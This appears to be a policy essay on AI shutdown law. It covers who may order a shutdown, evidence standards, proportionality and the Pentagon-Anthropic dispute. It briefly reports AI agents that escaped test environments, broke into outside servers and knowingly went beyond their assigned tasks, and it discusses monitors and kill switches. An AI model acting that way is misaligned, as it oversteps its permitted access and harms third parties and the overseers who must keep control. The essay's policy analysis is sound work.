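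Any licensing scheme would have to say when a developer acquires a right that the government cannot take away without due process. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers this the main due process problem for model licensing. A company owns the weights it has trained, but whether it has a right to run them before officials approve the model would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

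## Who should decide on a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A senior official should probably be able to stop a system at once, but only for a few days unless a judge approves a longer order. The developer should remain free to act sooner. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers want kill switches while it is still "dangerously unclear" who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Such public concern might lead Congress to create a shutdown power before settling those questions.

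### Four possible decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Resistance to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes | Knows its own system best | To its owners, and to courts after harm | Fair, but it faces commercial pressure |
| Cabinet secretary | Hours | Depends on the agency's testers | To the president and Congress | Weak |
| Judge | Hours to weeks | Little technical knowledge | Written reasons and appeals | Strong |
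| Independent body | Hours, if one member can act alone | Potentially strong | To Congress and the courts | Depends on how secure its members' jobs are |

At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts people when something looks dangerous. Axios reports that under a new rule, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In early July, OpenAI's evaluations resumed although nobody understood the warning signs. The same doubt should now lead to a pause. But a developer has a reason to delay a pause, because it may never have to pay for most of the harm its system does to others.

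Both House bills would leave the decision to a cabinet secretary, who can combine classified intelligence with reports from several companies. But the president can dismiss a secretary for refusing to act against a critic's product, or for wanting to stop one made by a favoured company. The secretary may also ignore the government's own testers, as the Commerce Department apparently did in June.

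Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and would bar every other agency from suspending one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A suspension would require a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, with nearly the same thresholds for damage and casualties as in the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

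Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design because it lost two products as a result of a letter from the Commerce Department. The design is still a good way to limit political pressure, because federal judges serve for life. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Few judges could assess a claim about an AI model without help, but they can appoint a neutral expert.

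An independent body could have both expertise and some distance from politics. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. It did not wait for an accident. But the commission licensed the plant and had inspectors there, and no American agency has that relationship with AI developers. Legal limits on dismissal also may not protect the body's members. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new AI body might at first be more useful for supplying evidence to whoever decides on a shutdown.

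### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

A dispute that began in February 2026 shows why many people do not trust a cabinet secretary with this kind of power, even though no AI system had escaped. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

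On 27 February President Trump and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced that they were cutting Anthropic off. Over the next few days they declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that it did not receive one written determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

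The government says it was protecting its ability to fight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that a supplier is a risk to a supply chain of weapons developers if its terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic describes its terms much more narrowly. International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic* reports that government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate Claude as it would a piece of hardware.

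The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it notice and a hearing, and had exceeded a statute meant for sabotage by adversaries. The entire justification was a four-page memorandum from Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The memorandum relied on a claim the government later dropped, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models it had delivered. Lin also found it contradictory that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its technology days before he called it a risk, according to MeriTalk's *Federal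 Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It attributed the ban to the failed contract talks and found no link to Anthropic's public statements. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike.

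Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

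The Pentagon had a reasonable case for buying from another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings was much harder to defend. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026).

The main lesson for a shutdown law is that vague wording can defeat its safeguards. A secretary who can shut down any model that "may pose a risk" could shut down a critic's model and might well win in court. Requiring the secretary to consider milder measures may not help much. Hegseth had to find that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, but the D.C. Circuit let him choose a complete break over a review of each military use of Claude. Congress should therefore list the events that justify a shutdown and require evidence that one of them has occurred.

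### Acting first and asking a judge afterwards

The main objection to letting judges decide is that they may be too slow. Anthropic filed its California case on 9 March, according to a brief by TechNet (2026), a technology industry group, and Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost seven months after the determination, even on an expedited schedule. In July, OpenAI's agents needed only three days to get from the public internet into Hugging Face's systems. A judge can issue a restraining order within hours, but one who doubted the government's case might want more evidence while the agent kept working.

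One compromise is a shutdown order that takes effect at once but lapses unless a judge approves it. American surveillance law already works this way in emergencies. The attorney general can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent before a judge has agreed, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The surveillance must stop if the court has not approved it by then.

A shutdown law could use the same period. The secretary would sign an order, which the developer would have to obey immediately. The secretary would then send the evidence to a judge within 24 hours. The judge would hear both sides, and the order would end on the seventh day unless the judge approved it. The law would also have to stop the secretary from issuing a new order every week on the same evidence, and let the judge extend the deadline if the developer caused a delay.

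Courts would probably accept review after the shutdown in a real emergency. The D.C. Circuit held that later review was enough in Anthropic's case because the government had to act fast. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the court pointed to the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute. Lin thought the government had not shown any such urgency. The secretary should therefore have to explain why the order cannot wait.

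The judge's approval must also be more than a formality. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three D.C. Circuit judges at a hearing in May questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision. Even Joel Thayer, who defends the Pentagon for a think tank close to Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that national security cannot end judicial review. Congress could tell the judge to decide independently whether the evidence is sufficient, not just whether the secretary's view was reasonable.

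The secretary should write down the evidence before signing the order, since officials can always find reasons afterwards. This record should state what the system did, how officials know which system it was, why they think the danger continues and why a milder measure would not be enough. If the government's own testers disagree, officials should tell the judge.

### Two possible errors

Whoever decides on a shutdown may stop a safe system or fail to stop a dangerous one. Shutting down a safe system angers customers immediately, but nobody can prove afterwards that it would not have caused a disaster. The mistake of leaving a dangerous system running may go unnoticed until people are hurt. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a design fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The regulator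 let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

A simple rule can weigh the two errors against each other. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss a shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of the outage. The expected loss is p × L if the system stays on. A shutdown reduces it to p × L × (1 − r) but adds C, so officials should shut the system down if:

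p × L × r > C

Suppose a shutdown would prevent half the loss (r = 0.5) and cost $250 million. If the threatened loss is $1 billion, the shutdown is worth ordering only if p is above 50%. If the loss is $10 billion, the threshold falls to 5%.

This makes it hard to choose a standard of proof. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. In the example, that standard would suit a $1 billion threat but be ten times too strict for a $10 billion one. A court could avoid the problem by treating facts and forecasts separately. The government might have to prove that an agent had probably left its test environment and still held stolen passwords. The judge would then weigh the danger that followed from those facts, even if a disaster was unlikely. For the first seven days, reasonable grounds to believe the facts should be enough.

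It is easy to overlook r. It was probably close to zero in the Medicare case, which OpenAI discovered too late. It may be just as low for an open-weight model with thousands of copies, no matter how dangerous the model is.

The rule also helps explain why a developer should not decide alone. If a company expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm but for the whole outage, its threshold for a shutdown over the $10 billion threat would be 50% instead of 5%. Officials may order a shutdown too readily, because the public would blame them for a disaster while customers and the company would pay for the outage.

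Nobody can measure p accurately for an event that has rarely or never happened. One honest expert might say 1% and another 30%, and in the $10 billion example that difference would change the decision. Deaths are also difficult to include. American regulators have valued a prevented death at roughly $13 million in assessing safety rules, so 50 deaths would add about $650 million to L. But shutting down a system that hospitals use can also cause deaths, and many people would object to putting a price on the lives in either group.

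The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act earlier than the rule suggests. A developer can restart a model after a mistaken shutdown, but nobody can reliably retrieve weights that an agent has copied to unknown computers. But if L includes human extinction, almost any p justifies a shutdown, and an official could use that reasoning against any model. The law should therefore require specific evidence about the system, however large the feared loss.

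### What an outage costs

Officials would not know C very accurately either. There seems to be no public estimate of what customers lost when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June. The models had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on them. Customers would lose much more if a model they had used for a year were withdrawn.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 gives some idea of how much a shutdown could cost. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the update cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that health care companies lost the most. Researchers in San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. The update crashed whole computers, most of which would keep working if an AI model went offline. But if a shutdown did cost $5 billion and prevented half of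 a $10 billion loss, it would break even only if that loss were otherwise certain.

In a federal survey, 71% of American hospitals said they used predictive AI connected to patient records in 2024, for example to identify patients likely to get worse. Much of this is specialised software that would keep working if a frontier model were shut down. Tools that draft doctors' notes are more likely to stop working, but doctors could write their own notes for a few days. Utilities seem to have published less about which of their tasks rely on a hosted model, so regulators should ask them before an emergency.

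Another reason to keep the first shutdown order short is that the length of an outage matters a great deal to most firms. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to run compliance checks on new clients and send them contracts. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could itself cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

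### Partial measures, compensation and restart

Lieu, one of the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, complains that in June officials had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". A milder measure can be the better choice even when a full shutdown would prevent more harm. Suppose cutting a model off from outside tools would prevent 40% of a $10 billion loss and cost $25 million. That would be worthwhile if p were above about 0.6%. The full shutdown in the earlier example would prevent another 10% of the loss and cost another $225 million, so it would be the better choice only if p were above 22.5%. Officials should therefore compare a full shutdown with the next mildest measure, as well as with doing nothing.

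Fallback systems reduce C. Mondaq suggests that firms prepare to switch to another provider, conventional software or manual work, and that they use older models where these work well enough, since officials are less likely to disable them. Switching to another provider might fail if all the disabled model's customers did so at once and overloaded its servers.

Customers would probably bear most of their own losses from a shutdown order. Under Anthropic's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, the company can suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for the consequences. Some cyber insurance covers business interruption. A fairer law would make the developer compensate customers if its negligence had led to the order, and make the government pay if the judge found the evidence insufficient. Having to pay would make officials more careful, but it might also make them hesitate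 in a real emergency. Capping the government's payments would reduce that risk.

The order should also state what the developer must do before it may run its system again. In June the Commerce Department lifted its controls after agreeing on guardrails with Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, but it had published no conditions in advance. About 20 months after grounding the 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator specified the changes to software, maintenance and pilot training that were required before the plane could return to service.

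An AI developer could restore its system in stages, starting with hospitals and other essential users if the model was safe enough for them. Once a judge confirmed the danger, the developer would have to show that it had met the conditions. Officials should then have a fixed time, perhaps ten days, to accept the repair or explain what was still wrong. If they did not respond, the developer could ask the judge to end the shutdown order.

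## When does a demand go too far?

A government's demand goes too far if it does not address the failure that occurred, if a milder demand would work about as well, or if it does more harm than it is likely to prevent. After an escape like the one in July, officials could reasonably order a developer to preserve evidence, report what happened, let outsiders test the model and show that it can shut its systems down. They would usually go too far if they demanded a copy of the weights, a feed of customers' activity or their own switch for shutting the systems down.

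### The proportionality test

Courts that apply EU law or the European Convention on Human Rights use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may restrict someone's rights, including a company's right to its property. The wording varies between courts, but a measure generally has to meet four conditions:

- The government has a legitimate aim, such as public safety.
- The measure helps to achieve that aim.
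- No milder measure would achieve it about as well.
- The burden on the people affected is in proportion to the benefit.

In 2013 the UK Supreme Court applied this test to an order that resembles the American actions against Anthropic. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it suspected that the bank's services helped Iran's nuclear programme. Preventing that was clearly a legitimate aim, but the court set the order aside because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk. The vote on this point was five to four, so judges applying the test can disagree.

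Officials may act without proving that a disaster is coming. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not settled whether the drug endangered people. The court still required some scientific evidence that the risk was more than hypothetical. A similar approach would suit AI, because nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophic escape.

American courts have no single test like this for business regulation, though some constitutional rules resemble parts of it.

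### California's "least restrictive" standard

California's November recommendations are similar. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could halt a model if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. It would have to use the "least restrictive measures" that would eliminate the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. Al Bayan adds that a full shutdown would be a last resort, and that the state could also step in if the company was unable to act.

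This standard requires the government to choose the least restrictive measure that would eliminate the threat, but not to weigh that measure's burden against its benefit. Suppose only a full shutdown would eliminate a threat, but it would also interrupt care at hundreds of hospitals. The shutdown would be the least restrictive sufficient measure even if it caused more deaths than it prevented. A partial measure that removed 95% of the danger with a tenth of the burden would not qualify, because it would not eliminate the threat. The requirement of a catastrophic threat or a serious loss of control makes such cases less likely, but the legislature could address them by also requiring that the burden be proportionate to the benefit.

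UA.News describes the standard as applying to shutdown orders. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also cap companies' use of AI to design its own successors. A cap could cost a company more than a short shutdown, so it should meet at least the same standard.

### A letter with seven demands

Imagine that a company is testing an unreleased model when one of its agents reaches the internet, breaks into a software firm's servers and copies some files. The company notices after four days and stops the test. Nobody is hurt. A week after the escape, a government agency sends the company a letter with seven demands:

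1. Preserve all logs and the model's weights.
2. Report the incident within 72 hours.
3. Give officials 45 days to test the model with its safeguards off.
4. Hand over a copy of the weights.
5. Stream all customer activity to the agency for the next five years.
6. Pass a shutdown drill.
7. Install a switch that officials can operate.

We assume that a statute authorises each demand, so only proportionality is in question. All seven demands have the same legitimate aim of protecting the public from another escape.

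### Evidence, a report and a drill

The order to preserve evidence is the easiest to justify, because storage is cheap and the company might never recover deleted logs. A narrower order would cover only the escaped model and the test runs, not customers' conversations, which have nothing to do with this escape. The company should keep the weights encrypted and disconnected from its network. If the agent could still reach the company's storage and the company had nowhere safe to move the weights, deleting them might be better.

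The 72-hour report is justified because the software firm needs to know what the agent took, and other organisations may need a warning. By the time the letter arrives, the company has known about the escape for three days, so it should be able to say which systems the agent entered and whether it has stopped. A milder demand would be for a short factual report that the company can correct later without penalty. If the agent were still active, 72 hours would be too long. California's recommendations include a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Al Bayan. If the company had already reported the same facts to another agency, a copy of that report should be enough.

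The company took four days to notice the escape, so the shutdown drill addresses a real weakness only if it measures detection as well as shutdown. The letter should define a pass, for example as stopping every planted agent within an hour of its first forbidden connection. Otherwise, officials could fail the company for almost any reason. A drill limited to the company's internal test machines would be less burdensome and sufficient here, because the escape began there. If a public product had escaped, officials would have a good case for including it in the drill, unless hospitals or utilities depended on it and had no fallback.

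### Testing and the weights

Officials can learn from logs what the agent did, but they would have to test the model with its safeguards off to learn what else it could do. The burden on the company depends on what it must stop doing during the tests. If it can go on selling its other products, the testing takes mainly staff time and some computing. A 45-day ban on releasing anything new may put the company behind its competitors, so officials would need stronger evidence of danger to impose one.

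A milder version would test only the model's hacking abilities and end as soon as officials had their answers. Another would leave the testing to independent organisations. Under California's plan, UA.News reports, these organisations would be licensed to assess models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. The demand would become unreasonable if the agency had no secure place to run the tests, because testing could then cause another escape. Even Britain's AISI has had agents act on the live internet without its approval.

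A demand for a copy of the weights goes too far because officials can run the same tests on the company's premises without the added risk of theft. The demand would be easier to justify if the company blocked the tests, tampered with the results or was about to go out of business. Even then, the company could deposit an encrypted copy with a third party and a court could hold the key, so officials could open the copy only with a judge's permission.

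### The customer feed and the switch

The customer feed would not help achieve the aim, because the escape happened in an internal test and watching customers would not have revealed it. The feed would also expose the private business of people who had no part in the escape.

EU judges have rejected less intrusive measures. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. The records did not include what people said, and the companies held them rather than the government. The court objected partly because the directive covered people with no link to serious crime. In 2020 it allowed general record-keeping during a serious threat to national security, but only for a limited period and with independent review. It allowed real-time collection of records only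 for people suspected of links to terrorism.

Officials could instead require an automatic alert whenever one of the company's internal agents makes a forbidden connection. This would be less intrusive than the feed and much more useful. If the company's public product had itself attacked other systems, officials could justify demanding logs from the accounts involved, for a few weeks and with a judge's approval.

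A shutdown switch that officials can operate would help if the company refused to stop its system or lost control of its own servers, but it would also give attackers a permanent target. In this case the company stopped the test itself, so requiring it to keep its own tested shutdown control, and letting officials order its use, would be less intrusive and probably sufficient. An official switch would be easier to justify if the company had defied a lawful order, or if the agent had taken over the accounts that administrators use to stop it. Even then, a cloud provider could often operate a second control, so officials would need their own switch only if no independent operator was available.

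The company's response to one demand can also change the case for another. If it preserves its logs and lets testers in, officials have little reason to take the weights. If it obstructs the testers or fails the drill, harsher demands become easier to justify. The agency should therefore start with the milder demands and impose the harsher ones only if they become necessary.

### Supporters and critics of a shutdown law

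Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act mostly present it as basic prudence. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says the government must be able to shut AI systems down "when they threaten national security". He considers the bill a first step and wants more work on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

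Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the bill to keeping "a foot ready at the brake". His group's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* describes a narrower power than Leahy does, under which officials could order a shutdown after a serious incident had occurred. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies able to monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those that cannot.

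Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The developer would operate that control, and none of the campaigners quoted by Lieu's office asks for a government switch, a copy of the weights or a customer feed. ControlAI wrote the text for *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a 5 Calls page that helps people phone their representatives, and claims there that the bill would require testing before deployment. The sponsors' summary lists no such requirement.

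Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that even a modest mandate could do harm. He told Reason that it could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies would do only what the government required instead of competing to be safer. He also thinks American developers would fall behind Chinese ones that the law does not bind, as he says happened with commercial drones. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, treats the switch itself as the danger.

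Facebook's experience partly supports Thierer's warning, since its official assessor approved its privacy controls even though the company knew about Cambridge Analytica. But competition on safety did not prevent the July breach, and there was no federal minimum at the time that could have made OpenAI complacent. Soon after the breach became public, Thierer also described it as a system doing what it was directed to do. METR and Redwood found that agents knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks, which counts against that description.

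### Civil-liberties groups and developers

Civil-liberties groups oppose some demands but not all. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, offered to discuss options for "responsible government interventions" in AI (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*). But EFF supported Apple in 2016 against an order to write code for the FBI. In 2010, it joined the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups in seeking changes to the proposed internet kill switch to protect free speech and privacy.

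Other groups have focused on openness. The Knight First Amendment Institute defends laws that require companies to disclose accurate facts, and Protect Democracy is suing to see the government's secret testing framework. Judging by these positions, they would probably accept the 72-hour report and oppose the customer feed. EFF would probably also fight a requirement to install a government switch.

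The developers accept some compulsory rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's "reverse federalism" plan, published in June. Under the plan, Congress would turn recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law, then override state rules and strengthen CAISI. OpenAI also appears to accept annual audits, since the Illinois law requires them. Anthropic's draft bill allows suspensions ordered by a judge.

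This is a big change since 2024, when several of the largest developers fiercely opposed California's SB 1047, which included outside audits and a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The companies also have a commercial interest in a single set of federal rules, which would save them work. But OpenAI's plan could also block stricter state rules, such as California's proposed 48-hour reporting deadline.

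The four groups differ mainly over how likely a catastrophic escape is, whether developers will act without being forced, and whether officials will use their powers well. Someone who shares both Leahy's fear of extinction and Thierer's distrust of government might want a strong shutdown power that courts or cloud providers control.

### How likely is a catastrophic escape?

The record so far leaves wide uncertainty about how likely a loss of control is to cause a catastrophe. California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its systems, and none is known to have caused one. If each incident had the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one in all 80 would be (1 − p)^80. This falls below 5% only when p is above about 3.7%, so by the usual statistical standard the record rules out only values above that.

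Either side could still be right. Another 80 incidents would have a 95% chance of including a catastrophe if the risk per incident were 3.7%, but less than a 1% chance if it were 0.01%.

The calculation also assumes that future escapes will resemble past ones, but newer models may be more dangerous, as AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest. Those tests were simulations with the filters off, so they do not show how often a real attack would happen or how much harm it would do.

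Widespread worry is weaker evidence. The 5 Calls page cites an open letter from July in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said that AI was developing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Their concern deserves attention because they know the technology, but the number of signatures does not measure the probability of harm. Reports of near misses would be better evidence, especially if they showed how often an escaped agent reached systems where it could have killed people.

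### Will developers act without being forced?

Developers have generally stopped their systems once they understood the danger. OpenAI ended the July runs itself, and Anthropic searched its past tests and disclosed what it found. In September OpenAI told Congress that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. But nobody has yet seen what a frontier developer would do if it disputed the danger and a shutdown would take its main product offline.

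Developers have been less reliable at noticing escapes and telling others. OpenAI missed the warning signs in May, told Australia late and filed no formal EU report about RubyGems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the company has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office. The legal duty to report is unclear, which may partly explain this.

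DW also notes that the industry's existing safety commitment is voluntary and would not stop a model that is still being tested. These failures are a good reason to require reports, log retention and drills. They are a weaker reason to give governments a shutdown switch, because no developer is known to have refused to stop an escaped system.

### Will officials use their powers well?

The American record in 2026 gives critics good reason to worry. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The June export order fits that description. In the Pentagon dispute, one court found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic, but another did not.

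There is also some evidence of restraint. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls after 18 days. The European Commission has much clearer powers to restrict a model, but by October it had only requested information. The worst American examples come from two disputes between one administration and one company, so they are weak evidence of how officials elsewhere would behave.

Distrust of officials is a stronger reason to reject some of the letter's demands than others. An agency could do little harm with a 72-hour report, and a court can review a shutdown order. But an agency could misuse a customer feed for years before outsiders noticed, and officials with their own shutdown switch could use it before a judge heard the company's objections.
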